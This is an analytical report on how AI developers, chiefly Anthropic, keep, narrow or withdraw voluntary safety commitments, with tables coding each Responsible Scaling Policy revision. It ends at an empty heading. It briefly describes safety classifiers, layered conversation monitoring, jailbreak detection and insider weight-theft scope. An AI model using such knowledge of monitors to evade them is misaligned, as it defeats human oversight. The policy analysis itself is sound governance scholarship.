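# How AI developers keep, weaken or strengthen their safety commitments and safety staffing

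## What developers have promised, and what can happen to a promise

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test them for dangerous abilities, add protections as those abilities grow, guard the models against theft and, in some cases, stop work if the protections fall short. Each of these promises is a safety commitment, meaning a developer's public statement that it will do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. Most are voluntary, and a company can usually rewrite the ones it made alone.

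A company's written commitments and its conduct can change in opposite directions. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Nine months later it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and the reporter named no published rule that required it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". Someone would have had to check both the policy and the training schedule to see that Anthropic had given up an obligation that year but still showed restraint.

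### Five kinds of commitment

Joint pledges are texts that several companies accept together, usually at a government's invitation. On 21 July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House, published in full in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws.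 The other four commitments were to develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on significant new models, research societal risks such as bias, and develop AI systems for problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can notice a missing report, but it is harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise to "prioritize" a line of research. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each release, and on the second reading a model that only matches its rivals isn't covered. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies, including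 Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Sixteen companies made the second large joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. It dealt more directly with catastrophic risk than the first. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. Companies without a safety framework agreed to publish one, with thresholds due before a summit in France in early 2025. *Common Elements*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the main requirements. A company must assess the risks of its models before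 deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, explain how it will keep risks within them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one.

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they set themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Anthropic signed in 2024, and its later changes to its own policy did not alter these commitments. A company can therefore drop a promise from one document while a similar promise stands in another. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government.

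A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

A single framework can contain promises of different strength. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, includes both steps that the company will take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not commit to carrying out alone. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The Roadmap lists safety goals on which the company grades its own progress. The Risk Report assesses the risks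 of its models and gives its reasons for proceeding. Anthropic (2026) said in its post on the new version that the Roadmap goals are not "hard commitments".

In a resource pledge, a company promises to devote staff, computing power or time to safety. The fifth Seoul commitment is an example. In the copy posted as *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promise to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the first four commitments. The pledge does not specify an amount, so a company could claim to meet it with a large or small budget.

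Limits on use are promises about who may use a model and for what. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan for partners who need its standard safeguards adjusted, for example to run safety tests. These partners would first go through a review of their trustworthiness and the benefit of their planned use. Anthropic labelled the description non-binding, so it is a weak example of this kind of promise.

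Governance promises set out who checks that a developer keeps its other promises. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has an officer who oversees compliance with the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report suspected violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. In April 2026 Anthropic gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its management that has authority over its board. The Trust may now request external review of Risk Reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers.

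### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic built its framework on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a misuse filter or security that prevents theft of its weights. A pause commitment covers the case where a model has reached the threshold but the safeguards are not ready. If-then commitments let a developer make promises about dangers that do not exist yet. Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework when language models were, in its words, "essentially chat interfaces".

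The most detailed example concerns biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold when its knowledge of biology could help someone make a dangerous weapon, and it then needs the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These consist of a security standard, which protects the model's weights from theft, and a deployment standard, which protects against misuse, mainly by people with fairly modest resources and expertise who want a chemical or biological weapon.

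To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models that read what the user types and what the main model writes, and block dangerous content. Under the company's October 2024 plan, the output classifier would update its score while the answer was being written, so that users would not have to wait for a check on the finished text. The company also planned slower monitoring, in which a model that costs little to run might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. A further layer would look for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safeguards, and patch them. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

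It proved harder to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold than to apply the safeguards. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing a quick test is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and it noted that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. In cases like this it applied the safeguards as a precaution. That is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, though Anthropic introduced the filters without a clear finding that any model had crossed the threshold. An outsider can therefore check more easily whether Anthropic applied the safeguards than whether a model required them.

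### Persistence, erosion and ratchets

A commitment shows persistence when it stays in force, in text and in practice, even though keeping it is a burden. If a promise is easy to keep, keeping it is little evidence of how firmly the company holds to it. Anthropic wrote that it could implement ASL-3 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs" but warned that this might not hold at higher levels. So the fact that its biological filters have stayed in place since May 2025 is only mild evidence of persistence.

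Erosion is the weakening of a commitment, whether the company rewrites it, narrows it or fails to carry it out. A ratchet is a pattern in which a commitment or a level of resources rises more easily than it falls. A single increase does not show a ratchet, because the company may later reverse it. The evidence has to include occasions when the company had reason to cut back and found it difficult.

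Because erosion can happen on paper or in conduct, it helps to ask about each separately.

| | The company acts on it | The company does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The text stands** | *Kept and followed.* Anthropic's filters against biological weapons misuse, in operation since May 2025 | *Kept but not followed.* Access to unreleased models for British government testers, which three of four developers had reportedly not given by April 2024 |
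| **The text is gone** | *Dropped but still followed.* Anthropic's training delay of November 2026, after it had removed its pause commitment (an approximate fit) | *Dropped and abandoned.* Anthropic's practice of setting out safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, which ended with version 3.0 |

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Politico reported the following April that this commitment had not been met, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The report alone is not enough to tell whether the five months of inaction were a breach or a slow start.

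Developers also commonly keep a promise only in part. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi credits AI companies with letting evaluators in but argues that they have held back full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted to smaller lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month limit.

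The training delay only loosely fits its place in the table. The old promise applied when safeguards fell short of a set requirement, whereas Amodei said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not require it to pause.

When a company removes a commitment from its policy, outsiders also struggle to tell whether it has stopped the practice, because the company has little reason to keep reporting on it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer lists radiological and nuclear risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the policy. Anthropic may have stopped testing for these risks, or it may be testing for them as before.

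### Why staff, computing power and time need their own measures

The table does not work well for resources, because a developer can let its safety effort shrink relative to its other work without rewording or breaking any promise.

A hypothetical company has 100 safety employees out of 1,000, and two years later it has 200 out of 4,000. Its safety staff has doubled, but its safety staff share, meaning safety employees as a fraction of all employees, has fallen from 10% to 5%. The company can truthfully announce the increase while a critic truthfully complains about the smaller share. Which figure matters more depends on the work. A team that maintains one set of filters may need a fixed number of people however large the company grows, but a team that reviews all the other researchers' work will fall behind if its share drops. A fixed allocation of computing power likewise becomes a smaller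 fraction of the total as the company buys more chips. For testing, the relevant measure is how much time evaluators get with a model before its release.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work from the teams that make its models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Such a transfer raises both the number and the share of staff working on safety. It also takes people away from capability work, which hiring 100 new safety researchers would not do. To assess the change, one needs the headcounts before and after, which give the new share, and the length of the transfers, because a company can send people back without announcing it.

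Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. Version 3.0 includes no such commitment. A minimum would give outsiders a figure to check. If the company set it as a number of people, the share of its staff working on those goals could still fall without breaking the commitment.

### The main documents by date

Anthropic's own log supplies the dates for the versions of its policy.

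- 21 July 2023: White House voluntary commitments, with eight further companies on 12 September
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0
- Late 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework
- 21 May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- 15 October 2024: Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0, followed by 2.1 (31 March 2025) and 2.2 (14 May 2025)
- 24 February 2026: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, with the first Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Report
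- 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026: versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3
- September 2026: Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence
- 30 November 2026: Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*

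## How a written commitment is changed

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The second version came thirteen months after the first, but after the complete rewrite of February 2026 the company issued four more versions in less than five months. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anyone who relies on a particular sentence in the policy needs to know who can change that sentence and where the change would appear.

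### Who proposes, who approves and what the public sees

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any change to it. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust and then decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic must then publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

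People outside the company can prompt a change. Readers of version 3.0 pointed to unclear wording in two places, and Anthropic clarified both in version 3.1 five weeks later.

The procedure includes no notice period or public comment, so outsiders may first read a new rule on the day it replaces the old one. The Trust has no veto over changes to the policy, although it has one over some smaller matters, such as the choice of outside reviewers. The Trust and the board must also both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The board could remove these powers from the policy after only consulting the Trust, though the Trust's authority over the board gives it some indirect protection.

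Changes to the policy can appear in three places. Besides the changelog, Anthropic keeps a web page that summarizes each update and, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. The page has no redline for the two largest revisions, 2.0 and 3.0, though marking up a complete rewrite would not help a reader much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

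Lighter rules apply to the non-binding goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy names no body that must approve a change to a goal. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious just because it cannot reach them, and its Risk Reports must cover any changes and missed goals. Anthropic moves old goals to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which keeps their original wording and target dates so that readers can compare the results with what the company first promised. One archived goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026.

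Some commitments lie outside both documents. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model that was clearly more capable. The amendment procedure covers changes to the policy, so it would not apply if the company dropped such a promise. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and these judgments can change its effect without changing its wording.

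OpenAI can change its safety framework without its board's prior approval, which Anthropic requires for changes to its own. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. A committee of the board can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

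Google DeepMind described its first framework, in May 2024, as exploratory and likely to evolve. It issued new versions in February and September 2025, each with a post that summarised the main changes. Calling a framework exploratory prepares readers for revisions but doesn't specify who must approve them. California law now requires large developers to publish their reasons for a material change.

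### The forms a change takes

The most visible way to change a commitment is to rewrite the document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the industry, arguing that a single developer cannot control the overall risk. The changelog explains eleven changes one by one for version 2.0, but for version 3.0 it has two sentences, one of which directs the reader to a separate post.

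A company can also keep a requirement but narrow a definition it depends on. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did this in a footnote about insiders, meaning people inside the company who might steal a model's weights. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic made this change shortly before it had to meet the standard, and put its ASL-3 safeguards into operation later that month.

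Anthropic did give a substantive reason. The biological danger it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is plausible, though a thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. The timing is harder to defend, because the reasoning didn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025, and Anthropic could have made the same argument when it revised the standard in October 2024.

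Changing a technical definition can change a commitment more than the wording suggests. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research itself. In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that test with two alternatives. The threshold was crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress was running at double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and automation was a plausible cause. Version 3.4 made the second alternative harder to satisfy by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company observed before AI contributed significantly.

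Suppose, for example, that the fastest sustained rate in the past was a ninefold improvement each year, and that without AI's help progress would by now have slowed to threefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so double the threefold rate is ninefold (3 × 3). Ninefold progress with AI's help would therefore be fast enough under version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require double the fastest past rate, which is eighty-one-fold (9 × 9).

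Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI that only offsets a slowdown gives little reason to expect acceleration. This is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but other duties depend on the same definition. For instance, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model past this threshold. Otherwise it must obtain one only when the Trust requests it, so a later crossing also postpones the automatic review.

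A developer can reduce a framework's scope by removing a whole subject from it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it through its rules on model behaviour and use. A model's persuasive ability, however strong, could therefore no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also stopped promising safety tests of fine-tuned models in general, and said that OpenAI's own list of changes left this out. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose, and it can bring out abilities that tests of the original model would miss. The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements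 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Sometimes a company breaks a rule and then loosens it. After finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six. It said that the three-month interval had made teams test often when they could have been improving their methods, and that the extra three days had led to better tests.

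The review that disclosed the late tests listed three other shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced the tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer, a margin showing that a model was still well short of a threshold. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Anthropic began tracking gaps of this last kind without changing the rule, but it changed the policy in response to the other three shortfalls, including the late tests. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it disclosed them voluntarily. Still, if a company usually responds to a missed requirement by editing it, its later compliance record will look better than it would have under the original rule.

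Delay can weaken a commitment even if its wording doesn't change. The Seoul signatories had promised to set their thresholds by the summit in France. Around the time of that summit, in February 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a draft framework. The draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, and the company said it would issue a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, released its Grok 4 model in July, and published the finished framework in August.

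Google promised at the White House in 2023 to report on significant new public releases, but its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. The company described the March release as experimental and treated the report as due at a later stage. If the promise does not cover experimental releases, developers can postpone their reports by labelling releases experimental.

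A company can also adopt a practice before its written policy requires it. When version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, the company noted that its previous report had already done so. In November 2026 Amodei described new voluntary steps that he hoped "to formalize over time". Until the company does that, it can drop them without going through the board.

### Every version of Anthropic's policy

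In the table below, "stronger" means that a change requires more of the company, and "weaker" means that it requires less. These labels describe only the commitment, and a weaker commitment does not always make a model more dangerous. "Substance" covers thresholds, tests and safeguards, and "procedure" covers reporting, review and oversight.

| Version | Change | Kind | Coding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
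| 1.0 (Sept 2023) | First version | Both | Baseline | No earlier text to compare |
| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | "AI Safety Level" now refers only to safeguards, no longer also to models | Substance | Neutral | Mainly a change of terms |
| 2.0 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously becomes a checkpoint instead of a threshold | Substance | Weaker | It prompts more tests and preparation, but no automatic safeguards |
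| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that advances AI research | Substance | Stronger | One more ability can trigger safeguards |
| 2.0 | An argument that the model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Both | Unclear | The company must make a positive case, but the board no longer approves the tests beforehand |
| 2.0 | Interval between full assessments rises from three months to six | Substance | Weaker | A model can go longer without a full assessment |
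| 2.0 | General principles replace figures such as the sixfold buffer | Substance | Weaker | Outsiders have fewer figures to check |
| 2.0 | ASL-3 sets outcomes instead of listing controls | Substance | Unclear | Strictness depends on how the company judges the outcome |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer covers large-scale attacks or distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs) | Substance | Weaker | Fewer attacks in scope |
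| 2.0 | Different safeguards for internal and trusted users | Substance | Weaker | Access controls and monitoring replace intensive red-teaming for these users |
| 2.0 | New reports on capabilities and safeguards | Procedure | Stronger | Decision-makers see the evidence in one place |
| 2.0 | Internal critique, outside expert input and a public page | Procedure | Stronger | More people can question a decision |
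| 2.1 (Mar 2025) | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Substance | Stronger | One more ability can trigger safeguards |
| 2.1 | Two separate levels for AI research ability | Substance | Neutral | More detail, with no clear change in strictness |
| 2.1 | A promise to reconsider thresholds at each upgrade replaces a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Substance | Weaker | The company no longer owes those tests by a set point |
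| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Substance | Weaker | Fewer possible thieves in scope |
| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Complete rewrite | Both | Weaker | The promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards goes; Risk Reports and the Roadmap arrive |
| 3.1 (Apr 2026) | New definition of the AI research threshold | Substance | Unclear | Two alternatives replace one, with a different baseline |
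| 3.1 | Clarification of how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports | Procedure | Neutral | No clear new duty |
| 3.1 | Explicit statement that the company may pause | Substance | Neutral | It already had this freedom |
| 3.2 (Apr 2026) | The Trust can request outside review, approves reviewers and receives regular briefings | Procedure | Stronger | Part of the control over review moves outside management |
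| 3.3 (May 2026) | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Substance | Unclear | A lower bar for harm but a higher one for ability |
| 3.3 | New approach to reports on individual models between Risk Reports | Procedure | Unclear | The changelog gives no direction |
| 3.3 | Minor changes of terminology | Substance | Neutral | No clear new duty |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Harder test for the AI research threshold | Substance | Weaker | Duties that depend on it begin later |
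| 3.4 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, receive unredacted Risk Reports | Procedure | Weaker | Fewer people can compare the full and public versions |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Procedure | Weaker | A report may leave out the latest models |
| 3.4 | The company must disclose every redaction | Procedure | Stronger | Readers know where information is missing |
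| 3.4 | Several reviewers may each review part of a report | Procedure | Unclear | More specialised review, but perhaps nobody outside sees the whole |

Of the 28 changes after version 1.0, eleven weakened the policy, six strengthened it, five were neutral and six were unclear. These totals give equal weight to the loss of the pause commitment and a 30-day reporting allowance, so they are a poor measure of how much weaker the policy became overall.

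Leaving aside version 3.0, which changed both substance and procedure, eight changes weakened the policy's substance and two strengthened it, while four changes strengthened its procedure and two weakened it. So for most of the period Anthropic gave itself more room to decide what safety requires, while giving others more opportunity to examine its decisions. Version 3.4 is a partial exception, because it contains the only two changes that clearly weakened procedure.

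### Codings open to dispute

Anthropic would probably dispute the coding of several changes as "weaker". It demoted the threshold for autonomous replication because it concluded that those abilities didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. If the original threshold was a mistake, correcting it didn't reduce safety, but the company still gave up a requirement. The longer testing interval may also have led to better tests.

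The coding of staff access to Risk Reports is also debatable. Anthropic said that some information was sensitive enough to restrict within a growing company, and limiting who knows a secret can be a safeguard. But the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. As the company grows, the minimum of 200 readers will be a smaller share of its staff.

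One could equally argue that one of the "unclear" codings in version 2.0 should be "stronger". Under the old approach, a model could pass a fixed set of tests that had missed a new danger. Under the new one, the company has to use whatever evidence is relevant to argue that the model is far enough from the threshold. This standard is more demanding if someone independent judges the argument, but easier to meet if the company only has to satisfy itself.

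The biological weapons threshold in version 3.3 is hard to code as weaker or stronger because it covers a wider range of weapons but requires a more capable model. Earlier versions concerned models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new definition includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists throughout the design and deployment of a weapon. A model that gave such a team significant help with only part of the work might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that could fully replace a specialist, but only for weapons on the scale of COVID-19, might cross only the new one.

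Version 3.0 has caused the most disagreement. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but credits it for saying so in advance. In a follow-up post under the same title, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan of action that the company can change at any time, so readers have to trust its intentions. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. They value the new reports but note that these still rely largely on the company's own account. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

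Both sides can accept "weaker" as the coding for the central promise, but they disagree about whether Anthropic would have kept that promise under pressure. If it would have, the rewrite removed a real constraint. Otherwise, the rewrite mainly corrected a false impression, and the new reports are a gain.

A table like this can also miss changes, because much of it relies on a changelog that Anthropic wrote. For example, the changelog's two sentences on version 3.0 don't mention the removal of radiological and nuclear risks. A reader has to compare the full texts to find such a change.

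## Why a promise to pause was withdrawn before it applied

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 without ever having paused because of it, and drew heavy criticism. An old problem in economics helps explain why a developer might drop such a commitment.

### Good promises that become expensive

Someone can make a promise sincerely and later have good reason to break it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. That is the best policy when the government announces it, but once people have built houses, the government does better to protect them than to let them flood. Builders foresee this and build despite the announcement.

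Similarly, a developer that promises to pause gains trust, influence and recruits early on. It bears the main burden only later, if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

A simple condition, offered only as an illustration with invented numbers, shows when a developer would give up. Let q be the chance that the promise will bind, D the cost of honouring it, and W the withdrawal cost, meaning what the developer loses in reputation, staff, customers or legal safety by dropping it. The developer withdraws when:

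q × D > W

Suppose D is 100 and W is 20. If the promise has a 5% chance of requiring a pause, keeping it has an expected loss of 5, which is less than W, so the developer keeps it. At 50% the expected loss is 50, and the developer drops it. The decision changes at 20%, where the expected loss equals W. A developer can therefore keep a promise for years and then withdraw it before it applies, only because it has become more likely to apply.

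The largest omission is the safety benefit of pausing. If the developer values that benefit at 70, the net cost of honouring the promise is only 30. At q = 50% the expected cost is 15, and the developer keeps the promise. But if the developer believes that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, and puts that harm at 20, the total cost rises to 120 and it withdraws the promise earlier, at a q of about 17%.

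The condition also doesn't account for a developer that withdraws its promise because it has learned that the promise requires the wrong thing. From outside, this looks the same as withdrawing a promise that has become inconvenient.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

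Anthropic also described how a pause would start and end. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. If a test showed that the model was approaching the dangerous level and the security measures for the next level weren't ready, the company would stop training and investigate.

The next step depended on the findings. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put in place the security measures for it. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them.

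Other passages suggest that the company took the possibility of pausing seriously. It promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", during which customers would keep the models they already had. It called its main ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

Anthropic said it would judge a model's risk against a baseline such as search engines and textbooks, and that it could relax its safeguards if dangerous information became more widely available. But it would not count the effects of rivals' language models, even if those models were just as dangerous, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom".

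In the same document, Anthropic warned that the policy would evolve but said it expected most amendments to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. In a later statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable aspect. A reader in 2023 had good reason to expect revisions, but much less reason to expect Anthropic to remove the pause commitment.

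### How the exception grew

The first version had an escape clause that let Anthropic set its own requirement aside in an "extreme emergency" where AI would help in the defence, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

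That was narrower than the clause METR suggested to developers in the same month. METR's wording let a developer keep scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways to prevent this. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the pause commitment and added detail. If the company couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. If those weren't enough, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any new model of comparable or greater ability until the security standard was in place.

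Yet the escape clause became much wider. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. The clause no longer required the other developer to be a rogue state or catastrophe to be imminent. Several companies were close to the frontier, so the new condition described a fairly ordinary situation.

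| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else restrict the model and pause training | No general duty to pause |
| What allows the company to proceed anyway | A reckless bad actor threatens imminent global catastrophe | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The company's own judgment that the benefits justify the risks |
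| What it must do in return | Consult governments and make its case publicly | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Publish its reasoning, with extra approvals if it relies heavily on comparison with rivals |

The wider clause probably made the promise easier to keep, because Anthropic could follow a rival past a threshold without withdrawing any commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle. They read the text correctly, but the clause still required another developer to cross the threshold first. thezvi points out that under version 3.0 Anthropic may be the first to cross.

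Anthropic was still repeating the pledge after work on replacing it had begun. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025 and opened with the same public commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he began pushing for it in February 2025. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that staff could read early discussion of something similar in January 2025. A company has to publish its current policy until it adopts another, and the replacement was still only a proposal. But outsiders couldn't tell that people inside the company were arguing for removing the promise.

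### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differ most clearly for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that no user, thief or malicious insider could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model wouldn't cause one by itself. The company itself plans ambitious research on security, central records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports with outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

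Anthropic dropped two other commitments along with the pause. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It had also planned for security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. According to Williams and Freund, a similar argument and that level of security now appear only among the industry recommendations, although the company may include some of the analysis in its Risk Reports.

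Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund stress that it lowered no existing safeguard. They describe the change as a shift in the starting point, from strong future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless to weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's new Risk Reports cover some models that the public can't use, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously inside the company. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. If it thinks that risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must set out what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. In 2023 the company refused to use other companies'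 dangerous models to justify its own, but it now allows the comparison as long as it also acknowledges when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

### The company's reasons

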